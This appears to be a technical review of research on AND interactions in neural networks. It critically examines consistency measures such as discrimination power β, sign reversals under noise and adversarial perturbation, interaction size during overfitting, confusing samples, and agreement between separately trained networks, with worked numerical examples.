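Later papers from the same circle of researchers kept the claim about large contexts but no longer used the score. In *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs*, Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2021) repeat that attacks usually affect interactions in large contexts, and list this among the practical uses of multi-order interactions. Deng and colleagues tested the claim in their 2021 paper on the representation bottleneck by changing how networks learn.

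Their method compares the network's output on two random sets of visible variables, one inside the other. Subtracting a rescaled version of the smaller set's output from the larger set's output leaves a quantity that depends mostly on interactions around a chosen range of context sizes. One additional training objective makes the network classify from this quantity alone, which strengthens those interactions. Another makes the quantity as uninformative as possible, which weakens them. The 2021 paper attacked ordinary networks and networks trained to favour large contexts, and the December 2025 paper by Deng and colleagues added versions that favour small and medium ones. The table shows the percentage of attacked samples that each network still classified correctly:

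| Contexts favoured in training | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercials, 5 layers | Commercials, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
| None (ordinary training) | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
| Medium | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
| Large | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

This is better evidence than a comparison of finished networks, because the researchers deliberately changed the interactions and robustness changed with them. The networks had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, so the differences in robustness aren't due to some networks being worse overall. But favouring small contexts gained only three to five percentage points, and the networks were small and handled tables with twelve columns (census records) or ten (television commercials). Neither paper reports this robustness test on images, where the peacock argument applies.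 The experiment also changes how strong the interactions are at each context size, and doesn't show whether their consistency matters.

The 2025 paper measures many more kinds of network, including vision transformers such as ViT and Swin and language transformers such as BERT and XLNet, and finds the same dip at medium context sizes in all of them. Deng and colleagues describe the joint effects in medium contexts as fluctuating strongly depending on which variables are visible. D(m) would be a natural way to check this claim about consistency and to see how much of the dip comes from cancellation, but they report only the strength of the averages.

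No one appears to have published D(m) for a transformer or a language model, so the 2021 result is a finding about one generation of convolutional image networks. The adversarial vulnerability it was meant to explain persists in newer systems. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* finds that two methods built on adversarially trained image encoders remain limited under strong attacks.

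## Does the same interaction push different samples in the same direction?

The disentanglement score does not measure whether an interaction's effect is consistent across samples, so it can be perfect even when two parts of a motorbike jointly raise the score for "motorbike" in one sample and lower it in the next. In 2023, Li and Zhang introduced a score for comparing effects across samples. They fix one interaction, such as the one between a motorbike's light and its front wheel, and check whether its effect in the same network has the same sign in many samples of the same category.

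They call the score "discrimination power" and write it β(S), where S is the set of variables in the interaction. Their paper examines whether interactions should be called concepts, and also tests whether a few interactions explain each output and whether the same interactions appear across samples and across networks. They argue that a meaningful pattern learned by a network should push most samples of a category towards that category, or most of them away from it. Different interactions in the same sample can still have opposite effects, and their net effect determines the classification.

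### Counting signs

The first step is to decide which effects are large enough to count. Li and Zhang find the largest absolute effect of any interaction in a sample, and treat an interaction as salient there if its own absolute effect is more than 5% of that maximum. (They also use higher thresholds when testing whether samples or networks share interactions.) Now take K samples of one category. Let k₊ be the number of samples in which S has a salient positive effect, and k₋ the number in which it has a salient negative one. Then

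β(S) = max(k₊, k₋) / (k₊ + k₋)

α(S) = (k₊ + k₋) / K

β is the share of S's salient effects that have the majority sign, and α is the share of samples in which S is salient. Suppose S is salient in five samples out of ten, and its effect is positive in four of those five. Then β = 4/5 = 0.8 and α = 5/10 = 0.5. The five samples without a salient effect lower α but don't affect β. Reversing all the signs would leave β at 0.8, because β measures how consistent the sign is, whether the interaction mostly raises or lowers the output.

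The majority is always at least half, so β runs from 0.5 to 1, whereas the pair ratio behind the disentanglement score runs from 0 to 1. If all the salient effects have the same magnitude, applying the pair ratio's formula to them gives

|k₊ − k₋| / (k₊ + k₋) = 2β − 1

A β of 0.8 therefore corresponds to 0.6 on the disentanglement scale. Comparing it directly with a disentanglement score of 0.7 would make the less consistent effect look more consistent. Even after conversion, the two numbers apply to different contexts.

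The conversion fails when the magnitudes differ, because β counts only the signs of the effects. If the four positive effects in the example were 0.1 each and the negative one were −5, β would still be 0.8 with a positive majority, but the average effect would be −0.92. The threshold doesn't prevent this, because it depends on the largest effect in each sample. An effect of 0.3 is salient if the largest effect in the sample is 4 (threshold 0.2), but not if it is 8 (threshold 0.4).

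To summarise a whole network, Li and Zhang average β over all interactions, weighting each by its frequency:

β̄ = Σ α(S)β(S) / Σ α(S)

The product α(S)β(S) is just max(k₊, k₋)/K, so K cancels and the average simplifies to

β̄ = Σ max(k₊, k₋) / Σ (k₊ + k₋)

The weighted average is the share of all salient effects in the data that have the majority sign of their own interaction. Suppose the network in the example has a second interaction, which is salient in only one of the ten samples. Its β is 1, because its only salient effect determines the majority sign. The plain average of the two interactions is 0.9, but the weighted average is (4 + 1)/(5 + 1), or about 0.83. The weights reduce the influence of rare interactions, whose β can easily be high by chance.

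The sums include sets of any size, even single variables, so the effect of a motorbike's front wheel alone counts towards β̄ in the same way as the joint effect of three parts. Li and Zhang break their averages down by frequency but not by interaction size, so it is hard to tell how much of a high β̄ comes from interactions between two or more variables.

"Discrimination power" is also too strong a name for β. Like the disentanglement score, β can't show whether an effect is specific to one category, because it uses samples from that category alone. For example, in a network that detects eyeglasses, the forehead and hair together might push every face slightly towards "eyeglasses", whether or not the person wears them. This interaction would have a β of 1 for photographs of people with glasses, but it wouldn't help the network distinguish them from people without glasses.

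### One rule, two signs

It is tempting to read a low β as a sign that the network treats similar samples by different rules. A small example shows why this can be wrong. Let the output be the product of two table columns, v = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are now the actual values in the columns and not markers for visible and masked. If b₁ and b₂ are the baseline values, the AND interaction of the two columns is

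x₁x₂ − x₁b₂ − b₁x₂ + b₁b₂ = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)

With both baselines at 0, a sample with the values (2, 1) has an effect of 2, and one with the values (2, −1) has an effect of −2. The same rule applies to both samples, but their second values are on opposite sides of the baseline.

For tabular data, the baseline is the column's average over the whole dataset. If every sample in a category is above average in both columns, β is 1. If some samples are above average and others below in one of the columns, β is lower. This is true even for a linear model, where a column with weight w has the solo effect w(x − b). So β depends on how the category's samples are spread around the baseline as well as on how the network responds to them.

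### Six tasks

Li and Zhang trained networks on two tabular datasets, three image datasets and one 3D point cloud dataset. The table lists the tasks, the networks' accuracy and the samples in which they compared interactions.

| Data | Task | Networks | Accuracy | Samples compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Has X won? | MLP-5, ResMLP-5 | 100% | Wins along the middle row |
| Wifi | Find an indoor location from signal strengths | MLP-5, ResMLP-5 | 97.75% | The fourth location |
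| MNIST | Is this digit a three? | LeNet, ResNet, VGG | 99.99–100% | 100 threes |
| CelebA | Does this face have eyeglasses? | AlexNet, ResNet, VGG | 99.53–99.66% | 50 faces with eyeglasses |
| CUB | Bird or background? | AlexNet, ResNet | 95.67–96.43% | 20 birds |
| ShapeNet | What kind of object is this? | PointNet, PointNet++ | 97.36–98.64% | 100 motorbikes |

MLP-5 is a network of five fully connected layers with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and ResMLP-5 adds connections that skip layers. The other designs date from 1998 to 2017, so the results are for small classifiers that predate large language models.

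Li and Zhang marked out eight to ten parts by hand so that S refers to the same thing in every picture or point cloud. A face has nine parts, including each eye, each cheek and the hair, and a bird has eight, from head to tail. These parts don't cover the background of a photograph, so they computed each effect with the background at many strengths, from fully masked to fully visible, and averaged the results. In photographs, then, both S and some of its surroundings vary between samples.

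The weighted average β̄ was usually above 0.8, so typically fewer than one in five salient effects went against the majority sign of their interaction. If the effects had equal magnitudes, this would correspond to a pair ratio above 0.6, which is a clear tendency but allows many exceptions.

The β values for two of the datasets need careful interpretation. There are only 20 birds, so an interaction in the lowest frequency band (salient in up to 20% of samples) has at most four salient effects, and its β can only be 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1. In tic-tac-toe, the choice of samples guarantees some of the consistency. Li and Zhang compare only boards on which X has filled the middle row, so those three squares always have the same values. Since I(S) depends only on the values inside S, each square, each pair of them and the full row must have the same effect on every board. These seven sets therefore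 have a β of 1 wherever they are salient, whatever the network has learned.

The motorbikes are a better test because wheels and frames differ in shape between samples. In PointNet, the interaction between the light, the front wheel and the middle of the frame was positive in all five motorbikes Li and Zhang show. The interaction between the handle, the front wheel and the front of the frame was usually negative.

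As with pairs, a negative effect can be a correction for overlap between smaller groups of parts, so it doesn't mean that the parts together look unlike a motorbike. Suppose a network's output is 0 when at most one of the three parts is visible, and 1 when two or three are. Each pair then has an effect of 1. The triple has an effect of 1 − 3 = −2, because the three pairs would otherwise add up to 3, even though the output never falls as parts appear. Such a correction can be just as consistent across samples as a pattern that people would recognise.

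### Three attempts to break the pattern

Li and Zhang knew that the effects might be just a mathematical transformation of the output, since any function can be decomposed exactly into AND interactions. They therefore constructed three cases in which a network should have no meaningful patterns to learn, or no reason to learn them.

In the first experiment, they trained an MLP-5 on the wifi data several times, giving random labels to a larger proportion of the training samples each time. A network can fit random labels only by memorising individual samples, so it should learn fewer features that a whole category shares. β̄ fell as the proportion of random labels rose.

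In the second case, the researchers corrupted the inputs instead of the labels. They scaled each column of the wifi data to a variance of 1, then replaced every sample x with (1 − δ)x + δε, where ε is normally distributed noise with the same variance. The data are clean at δ = 0 and pure noise at δ = 1. Again, β̄ fell as the noise increased.

Noisy inputs may lower the score for two reasons, though. Li and Zhang favour the explanation that training on them leaves the network with less regular patterns. But noise also pushes values across their baselines, which in the x₁x₂ example can reverse an effect without any change in the rule. If the samples used to measure β were as noisy as the training data, part of the drop could have occurred even in a network that had learned the clean pattern perfectly. Measuring every network on the same clean samples would separate the two effects. The random-label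 experiment is less open to this objection because it doesn't change the inputs.

For the third case, Li and Zhang made the task solvable by colour alone. They recoloured the bird images so that every bird was blue and every patch of background was red. The networks reached 100% accuracy on these images, compared with about 96% on the originals. This time Li and Zhang measured κ, the share of the total strength of salient interactions that comes from sets of several variables. It was usually low for networks trained on the recoloured images, so they seem to have relied mostly on separate patches rather than combinations of them.

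Li and Zhang report κ for this case but not β, and the two measures would probably lead to opposite conclusions. For example, a network that only adds up the blueness of the patches has no interactions between them. The baseline is the average colour over the dataset, and every part of a bird is bluer than that, so every part has a positive solo effect in every picture. The network therefore gets a perfect β̄ of 1, even though, by Li and Zhang's account, such a network has collapsed to a simple model that doesn't encode visual concepts.

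In the two noise experiments, β̄ fell when the data contained less for a network to learn. This rules out the possibility that a high β̄ follows from the arithmetic of the decomposition, because it would then have stayed high however the network was trained. β therefore responds to learnable structure, but the experiments don't show that this structure consists of concepts. A network can also learn a colour cue, or the tendency of one wifi signal to be stronger in one room than in the others, which a linear model can exploit without any interactions.

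Smoothness could also account for much of the pattern. Samples from the same location have similar signal strengths, so a network whose output changes gradually will respond to them similarly. Random labels force the network to produce different outputs for neighbouring samples, so its output changes more abruptly and its effects are less consistent. If so, β̄ measures how uniformly a network responds within a cluster of similar inputs.

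Measuring β̄ for an untrained network and for a linear classifier trained on the same table would help to decide between these readings. The untrained network, with its random weights, has learned nothing but may still respond smoothly. If either had a β̄ near 0.8, a similar score for an MLP-5 would be weak evidence of anything more sophisticated. Repeating both noise experiments on images would also be useful, since they used one small network design and one table.

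### From a measurement to a premise

Later papers often cite the finding but seldom measure it again. For example, *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN* (2024) repeats that an interaction's effects on different samples are usually all positive or all negative. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) lists consistent direction among the properties that make interactions a faithful explanation, and cites earlier observations on various networks. An average above 0.8 is weaker than either summary suggests, because up to a fifth of the salient effects could still have the less common sign.

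Within months, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to extend the idea to a language model, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT-1.3b, in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled into Symbolic Concepts?* In their experiment on "discrimination power", they listed the strongest effects in four sentences and judged that most of them agree with human understanding, but they didn't compute β. For example, when the model predicts "motion" after a sentence ending in "Newton's laws of", "laws" has an effect of 5.99, "Newton's" has 3.73 and the two together have 1.10. These effects are plausible, but a list drawn from unrelated sentences can't show whether any effect keeps its sign from one sentence to another.

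Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing this. Shen and colleagues collected differently worded sentences that lead to the same next word, such as two descriptions of diabetes as a condition that affects how the body uses glucose. They compared the strongest interactions among the words that both sentences contain. If an interaction has effects of 2 and 1 in the two sentences, the overlap is 1 out of a maximum of 2. If the effects are 2 and −1, their signs are opposite, so the overlap is 0 out of a maximum of 3. The similarity score is the sum of the overlaps divided by the sum of the maximums, and it ranges from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.565 for the five strongest interactions in each sentence and 0.416 for the thirty strongest.

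This similarity drops when signs differ, when sizes differ, or when an interaction is among the strongest in only one sentence. A value of 0.5 could come from effects that always agree in sign but differ twofold in size, so it can't be converted into a β. The decline from 0.565 to 0.416 suggests that the strongest interactions carry over between sentences better than weaker ones.

*Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* (He et al., 2025) builds the idea behind β into its definition of a generalizable interaction, which must occur often in the test data and have a consistent effect on the classification of a category. In the paper's example, red features and a long beak together consistently raise a bird classifier's score for "flamingo". He and colleagues test for this by checking whether a second network, trained on the test data, has the same interaction, because counting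 signs across the test samples would require an exhaustive search. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues returned to the motorbikes and the faces with eyeglasses and measured how often the same sets are salient in different samples, without requiring their effects to agree in sign. There appears to be no published β for a large language model or a vision transformer.

The closest experiment to a sign test on modern language models changes the text around the input. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions in several formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The variables were the words of the question and its options, which stayed the same across formats. The template around them changed and was never masked. This complements Li and Zhang's design, which changes the values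 inside S and masks most of the surroundings.

The results were much less stable. When a change of template altered the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign, roughly what chance would produce. Only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and stayed between half and double their original size. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" moved the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.5175 to −0.0594, while that of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.6242 to 0.6076. Even when the answer stayed the same, most salient interactions changed sign or changed substantially in size.

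These figures aren't directly comparable with a β̄ of 0.8. The reversal rate of about half comes only from cases in which the model changed its answer, so some effects had to change too. The study's sensitivity score also includes interactions that are salient under only one of the two templates. If the sign counts include them too, they count effects that are close to zero under the other template, where the sign means little. Li and Zhang's β excludes such effects. A fair comparison would count reversals only among interactions that are salient under both templates.

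## Which interactions are inconsistent, and when in training do they appear?

The average β̄ that Li and Zhang report doesn't show which interactions are inconsistent. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts interactions by size, meaning the number of variables involved, and concludes that large ones are the least consistent. Later papers from the same group track interaction size through training and link large interactions to overfitting, in which a network fits its training samples in ways that don't carry over to new ones.

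### Sign reversals under small perturbations

Zhou and colleagues compare each sample with an adversarial copy of it. They take the interactions that are salient in the original, by the same 5% threshold that Li and Zhang use, and count how many have the opposite sign in the copy:

r(m) = average over samples of: (salient interactions of size m that change sign) / (salient interactions of size m)

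Here m is the number of variables in the interaction, not the context size. If a photograph has eight salient interactions of size four and the attack reverses two of them, the photograph contributes 2/8 = 0.25 to r(4).

The ratio rose with interaction size in all four networks tested. AlexNet and VGG-11 were trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), and the other two, both seven-layer fully connected networks, were trained on census records and television data.

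Part of this rise may come from the way r(m) counts reversals. An interaction only has to be salient in the original, so an effect that falls from just above the threshold to just below zero counts as a reversal. If large interactions are more often close to the threshold, their ratio will be higher for that reason alone. Larger interactions also receive more of the attack, because I(S) depends only on the values inside S, and a larger S contains more of the patches the attacker changed.

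### Why noise affects larger interactions more

Zhou and colleagues support the result with a theorem about random noise. They add an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance δ² to each input variable, and assume that each variable's original value is the same distance α from its baseline.

The proof starts by expanding the network's output as a Taylor series around the fully masked sample. The series is a sum of products of the differences xᵢ − bᵢ, where bᵢ is the baseline of variable i. Masking a variable makes its difference zero, which removes every product that contains it. I(S) is therefore the sum of the products that contain every variable in S and no other variables. For v = x₁x₂ and S = {1, 2}, the only such product is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂).

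Next, they divide each product by its value without noise. If every variable in S appears once, the result is

(1 ± ε₁/α)(1 ± ε₂/α)…, with one factor for each variable in S,

where εᵢ is the error in variable i. Each factor has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1 + δ²/α². The errors are independent, so the means multiply, and so do the mean squares:

mean = 1, variance = (1 + δ²/α²)^|S| − 1

Products with higher powers behave similarly. The theorem states that the mean square grows roughly exponentially with |S|, while the mean stays close to 1. Zhou and colleagues argue that the products within one interaction tend to rise and fall together, so the variance of I(S) should also grow roughly exponentially.

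The growth is clearly exponential only when the noise is large. If δ is half of α, the variance is 0.25 for one variable and about 8.3 for ten, which is 33 times as much. If δ is a tenth of α, the variance is 0.01 for one variable and about 0.105 for ten, so the variance is almost proportional to the number of variables.

A larger variance also doesn't necessarily cause more sign changes. One of these products can change sign only if the noise pushes at least one variable past its baseline, which practically never happens when δ is a tenth of α. But small noise can change the sign of I(S) if the interaction contains several products with coefficients of opposite signs that nearly balance. The theorem doesn't determine how often this happens, because the coefficients depend on the network.

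The formula for I(S) adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs, each of which can contain an error. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* shows that if these errors are independent and each has variance σ², the interaction has variance 2^|S|σ². Subtracting outputs doesn't reduce the variance, because the variance of a difference between independent errors is the sum of their variances. The variance is therefore 4σ² for an interaction of two variables and 1,024σ² for an interaction of ten.

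Suppose an interaction's true effect is 1 and each output has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. For an interaction between two variables, the measured effect has a standard deviation of 0.2, and its sign is wrong about once in 3.5 million measurements. For an interaction among ten variables, the standard deviation is 3.2, and the sign is wrong 38% of the time.

Errors caused by a change to the input aren't independent, though, because many of the masked samples contain the same altered variable. In a linear network, altering x₁ changes v({1}) and v({1, 2}) by the same amount. These outputs have opposite signs in the formula for the pair's interaction, so the changes cancel and the interaction stays at zero. Only changes that depend on several variables at once can build up.

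To test the prediction, Zhou and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the inputs of trained networks and found that the variance of interaction effects did grow roughly exponentially with interaction size. They averaged the variance over all interactions of each size, including those that were not salient, and didn't compare it with the strength of the effects. The experiment shows that large interactions fluctuate more, but r(m) is more direct evidence that they change sign.

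### From training samples to test samples

Zhou and colleagues also examine whether interactions have similar effects in training and test data. For each category and interaction size, they average the effect of every possible set S over the training samples, and separately over the test samples. They compare the two lists with the score that Shen and colleagues used for reworded sentences, a version of the Jaccard similarity that divides the total effect the lists share by their combined total. In this invented example, there are three interactions:

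| Interaction | Training average | Test average | Shared | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The similarity is (2 + 1 + 0)/(3 + 2 + 2) = 3/7, or about 0.43. To keep the signs apart, the method gives every interaction one entry for its positive part and another for its negative part. C has the entries (1, 0) in training and (0, 1) in testing. Taking the smaller value of each entry adds 0 to the numerator, and taking the larger value adds 2 to the denominator. If the method ignored signs, C would match perfectly and the similarity would be 4/6, or about 0.67.

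The similarity fell as interactions grew larger, both in the networks for tabular data and in three image networks trained on MNIST. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports the same decline on three more image datasets. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also reports it in BERT-Tiny, a small language model that classifies sentences from film reviews.

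The method can miss inconsistency because it averages over samples before making the comparison. If an interaction has an effect of 1 in half of the samples and −1 in the rest, its average is zero in both lists, so it doesn't affect the similarity.

The measure can also show differences where the network has none. A weak interaction's average may be positive in one set of samples and negative in another purely by chance. Comparing two random halves of the test data would show how much of the decline comes from this sampling error. In photographs, the same patch positions can also show different things from one picture to the next, and the more patches an interaction has, the less likely they all are to match, but this can't explain the decline for tables.

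### How interaction size changes during training

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks interactions through training by adding up their positive and negative effects separately at each size. The total positive strength A⁺(m) is the sum of all positive AND and OR effects of size m. The total negative strength A⁻(m) is the sum of the absolute values of the negative effects of that size. If the effects of size two are 3, 1 and −2, then A⁺(2) = 4 and A⁻(2) = 2, and these interactions together contribute 2 to the output.

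The researchers trained VGG-11, VGG-16 and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, bird photographs and Tiny ImageNet. They trained BERT-Medium on the film-review sentences. Each analysis used ten patches or words and counted only salient interactions. To increase the overfitting, they gave random labels to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training samples and 5% of the bird photographs.

Before training, when an image network's parameters are still random, medium-sized interactions account for most of the total interaction strength. Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible interactions of each size. Ten variables form ten sets of size one, 252 of size five and only one of size ten. If all effects are random noise of similar strength, medium-sized interactions can account for most of the total even if each is no stronger than the effect of a single variable. BERT-Medium is an exception because it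 had already learned from a large body of text and started with mostly small interactions.

During **normal learning**, while the losses (the errors that training tries to reduce) remain similar on training and test data, medium and large interactions weaken and small ones strengthen. By the end of this phase, small interactions account for most of the strength. Zhang and colleagues observed this again in 2026 in a VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, where interactions of one or two variables dominated after eight of 256 passes through the training data.

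**Overfitting.** Larger interactions return once the test loss begins to separate from the training loss. Cheng and colleagues subtract the totals at the end of normal learning from the later totals and find that the change is again concentrated in medium-sized interactions. The new effects include many positive and many negative ones, so they largely cancel.

In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues defined the start of the second phase as the moment when the gap between the losses began to widen, so the phase and the gap start together by definition. They observed that interactions grow after that moment in networks for images, text and three-dimensional point clouds.

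Larger interactions aren't necessarily harmful, either. In the same study, test accuracy keeps improving in the second phase. He and colleagues therefore divide training into three phases. In the middle phase, the network learns increasingly complex interactions while the test loss still falls. In the last phase, the gap widens and the test loss may rise.

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* offers a mathematical explanation for the order in which interactions appear. It models training as fitting the finished network's interactions under noise that gradually fades. On average, the noise adds 2^|S|σ²w² to the squared error for an interaction among |S| variables with effect w. For the same w, this penalty is eight times as high for five variables as for two. When the noise is strong, only interactions among few variables reduce the error enough to be worth learning,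 but interactions among more variables become worth learning as it fades.

The predicted distributions match the measured ones well in several networks. However, the researchers took the final interactions from the trained network and chose the noise level that best matched each stage. The fit supports the predicted order, but it isn't independent evidence that fading noise causes it.

### Do large interactions cause overfitting?

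Cheng and colleagues tested the link between noise and medium-sized interactions by adding random noise to the parameters of trained networks, or adversarial changes to their inputs. The resulting changes in the interactions were again concentrated at medium sizes, as the counting argument predicts for any random disturbance. This result doesn't show that the interactions a network learns while overfitting are also random.

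Wrong labels, which a network has to memorise, provide better evidence. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 with up to 30% wrong labels, and large interactions generally grew stronger as the share of wrong labels rose. Zhang, Lin and colleagues mislabelled only 0.17% of the training samples and found that the same network used much larger interactions for those samples than for the others.

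Deng and colleagues (2025) used the training objectives from their robustness tests to change the interactions directly. Networks trained to favour large contexts fitted their training data almost perfectly and had the largest gaps between training and test loss. Networks trained to favour small contexts had the smallest gaps but much higher training losses, and a network that learns less from its training data has less opportunity to overfit. The objectives also control the size of the contexts rather than the size of the interactions.

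Large interactions can be hard to learn even when they are correct. In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a five-layer network to output the product of some of its ten inputs, each 0 or 1. The network learned products of a few inputs directly, but for products of many inputs it first learned a mixture of smaller interactions and only later removed them. The researchers infer that large interactions are less likely to generalise. However, the training data contained all 1,024 possible inputs, so there were no unseen inputs on which to test generalisation.

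### Confusing samples

The large, cancelling interactions that appear during overfitting are concentrated in a minority of samples, which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues call "confusing samples". In the other samples, the interactions change little and remain mostly small.

Confusing samples only partly overlap with high-loss samples, those for which the network gives the correct category a low probability. A sample is confusing because it has large effects that cancel each other, whereas its loss depends on the sum of all the effects. The invented samples below show all four combinations of confusing or not confusing and high or low loss. The output is the log-odds of the correct category and is zero when everything is masked.

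| Small interactions | Large positive | Large negative | Output | Probability of correct category | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 | 0.5 | 62% | Confusing, higher loss |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% | Not confusing, higher loss |
| 4 | 5 | −5 | 4 | 98% | Confusing, low loss |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 98% | Not confusing, low loss |

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found both mixed cases in VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20 trained on MNIST. Some high-loss samples had few interactions of any kind, so little supported the correct answer. Some confusing samples had a low loss because they also had many small interactions that didn't cancel. High confidence on a sample therefore doesn't rule out overfitting on it.

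Most high-loss samples were also confusing, but the researchers created some of them by mislabeling 27 images. The overlap may be smaller among samples that are difficult for natural reasons, such as poor lighting. The researchers also used adversarial training in this comparison, which may have changed the interactions.

Later experiments identified confusing samples by the average size of each sample's interactions, weighted by strength. This measure leaves out cancellation because large interactions rarely appeared without it, so a sample whose large interactions all supported the correct category would still count as confusing. By this measure, networks with similar accuracy often have different confusing samples, mainly because their first layers differ.

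### Changing sign and cancelling out

These papers treat two kinds of disagreement as signs of poor generalisation. An interaction may change sign from one sample to another, or different interactions may cancel within one sample. Either can happen without the other, as two interactions S and T show:

| | S in sample 1 | T in sample 1 | S in sample 2 | T in sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling without changing sign | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
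| Changing sign without cancelling | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |

Only the second row shows inconsistency across contexts. Its effects don't cancel within either sample, but both interactions change sign between samples, so each has a β of 0.5. In the first row, the effects cancel completely in both samples, but S is always positive and T is always negative, so each has a β of 1.

Random noise produces both kinds of disagreement, which may be why the papers discuss them together. But cancellation can also come from conflicting evidence. If a film review praises the acting and criticises the plot, some phrases push the prediction up and others push it down, even if each phrase has the same effect in every review.

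The evidence that large interactions change sign comes from r(m), which compares a sample with a slightly altered copy. The evidence from training covers the interactions' size and whether they cancel. None of these studies calculates β for each interaction size before and after overfitting, so it is unclear whether the large interactions that appear late in training are inconsistent across a category or only cancel within individual samples.

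Cancellation is also common in networks that work well. Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure it with a coefficient η. They group interactions by size and type (AND or OR), sum the effects in each group, and take the absolute value of each sum. η is the total of these values divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the individual effects. It is 0 if the effects in every group cancel completely and 1 if none cancel. It resembles the pair ratio, but it combines different interactions in one sample.

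The average η was 0.376 for language models such as Qwen2.5 and 0.247 for image networks trained on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues describe this as limited cancellation, because their argument holds as long as η is not close to zero. But at 0.247, the stronger sign at each size accounts for only about 62% of the total absolute effect. Some of this cancellation may come from the many weak interactions that η includes. Even so, cancellation alone is poor evidence that a network has overfitted.

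## Do separately trained networks agree on an interaction's direction?

The disentanglement score and β each describe one trained network. Training usually starts from random parameters, so a second run on the same data produces a different network. An interaction specific to one run can still have the same sign in every context and every sample of that run, which would give it perfect scores.

This can happen even when networks make identical predictions. Take an invented table with three columns, a, b and c, whose values are 0 or 1, and let c always be a copy of a. The correct output is 1 if a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Three networks fit this table perfectly. The last two columns below give the AND interactions for a sample in which all three values are 1, with baseline values of 0:

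| Network | Function | Effect of a and b | Effect of b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ab | 1 | 0 |
| B | bc | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2ab − bc | 2 | −1 |

In network C, the effect of b and c is −1 whether or not a is visible, and it is negative in every sample where it is nonzero. In network B, it is just as consistently positive. We can't use the data to choose between the two networks, because a and c are identical unless one of them is masked. Exact copies are rare in real data, but neighbouring image patches and closely related columns can be nearly identical.

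### Counting shared interactions

Li and Zhang compare networks with an overlap measure, γ. Let Ω₁ and Ω₂ be the sets of salient interactions that two networks have for the same sample. Then

γ(Ω₁ | Ω₂) = |Ω₁ ∩ Ω₂| / |Ω₁|

γ is the share of the first network's salient interactions that are also salient in the second. Li and Zhang averaged it over samples for networks with the same architecture but different starting parameters, and for networks with different architectures. They kept the second network's threshold at 5% of its largest effect and raised the first network's from 5% to 30%. As the threshold rose, γ increased from about 0.5 to 0.95, so stronger interactions were more likely to be salient in both networks. For random sets of interactions of the same size, γ was usually below 0.05.

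The random comparison is easy to beat, though, because salient interactions in trained networks tend to involve few variables. Ten variables have 1,024 subsets, so if 50 of them are salient in the second network, a random subset has about a 5% chance of being one of them. But only 55 of the subsets contain one or two variables. If two networks each had 40 salient interactions drawn at random from those 55, γ would average 40/55, or about 0.73. A fairer comparison would use random interactions with the same mix of sizes as the salient ones.

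γ also ignores signs. In the invented table, the only salient interaction of network B is the one between b and c. It is salient in network C too, so γ is 1, although the two effects point in opposite directions.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues looked for shared interactions in larger language models, comparing Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Both pairs shared many interactions, especially those of one or two words, and the researchers conclude that good networks for the same task converge on similar interactions. However, a one-word "interaction" is that word's solo effect, so some of the strongest agreement doesn't involve joint effects. Language models also learn from overlapping text, which makes their training less independent than it looks.

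### Requiring the same sign

The 2025 test by He and colleagues does check the direction. They train a second network on the test data and call it the baseline network (it has nothing to do with the baseline values that replace masked variables). An interaction S that is salient in the original network gets the score

G(S) = 1 if |I_base(S)| > τ and I(S) × I_base(S) > 0, and 0 otherwise

where I(S) is its effect in the original network, I_base(S) is its effect in the baseline network on the same sample, and τ is the threshold for salience. The product is positive only if the two effects have the same sign.

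Suppose τ is 0.1 and a bird's red feathers and long beak have a joint effect of 0.8 on the score for "flamingo". If the effect in the baseline network is 0.3, it exceeds the threshold and the product of the two effects is 0.24, so the interaction passes. If the baseline effect is −0.5, the interaction is still salient, but the product is −0.4, so the interaction fails. γ would count both cases as agreement. The test doesn't compare the sizes of the two effects, so a baseline effect of 0.11 would also pass.

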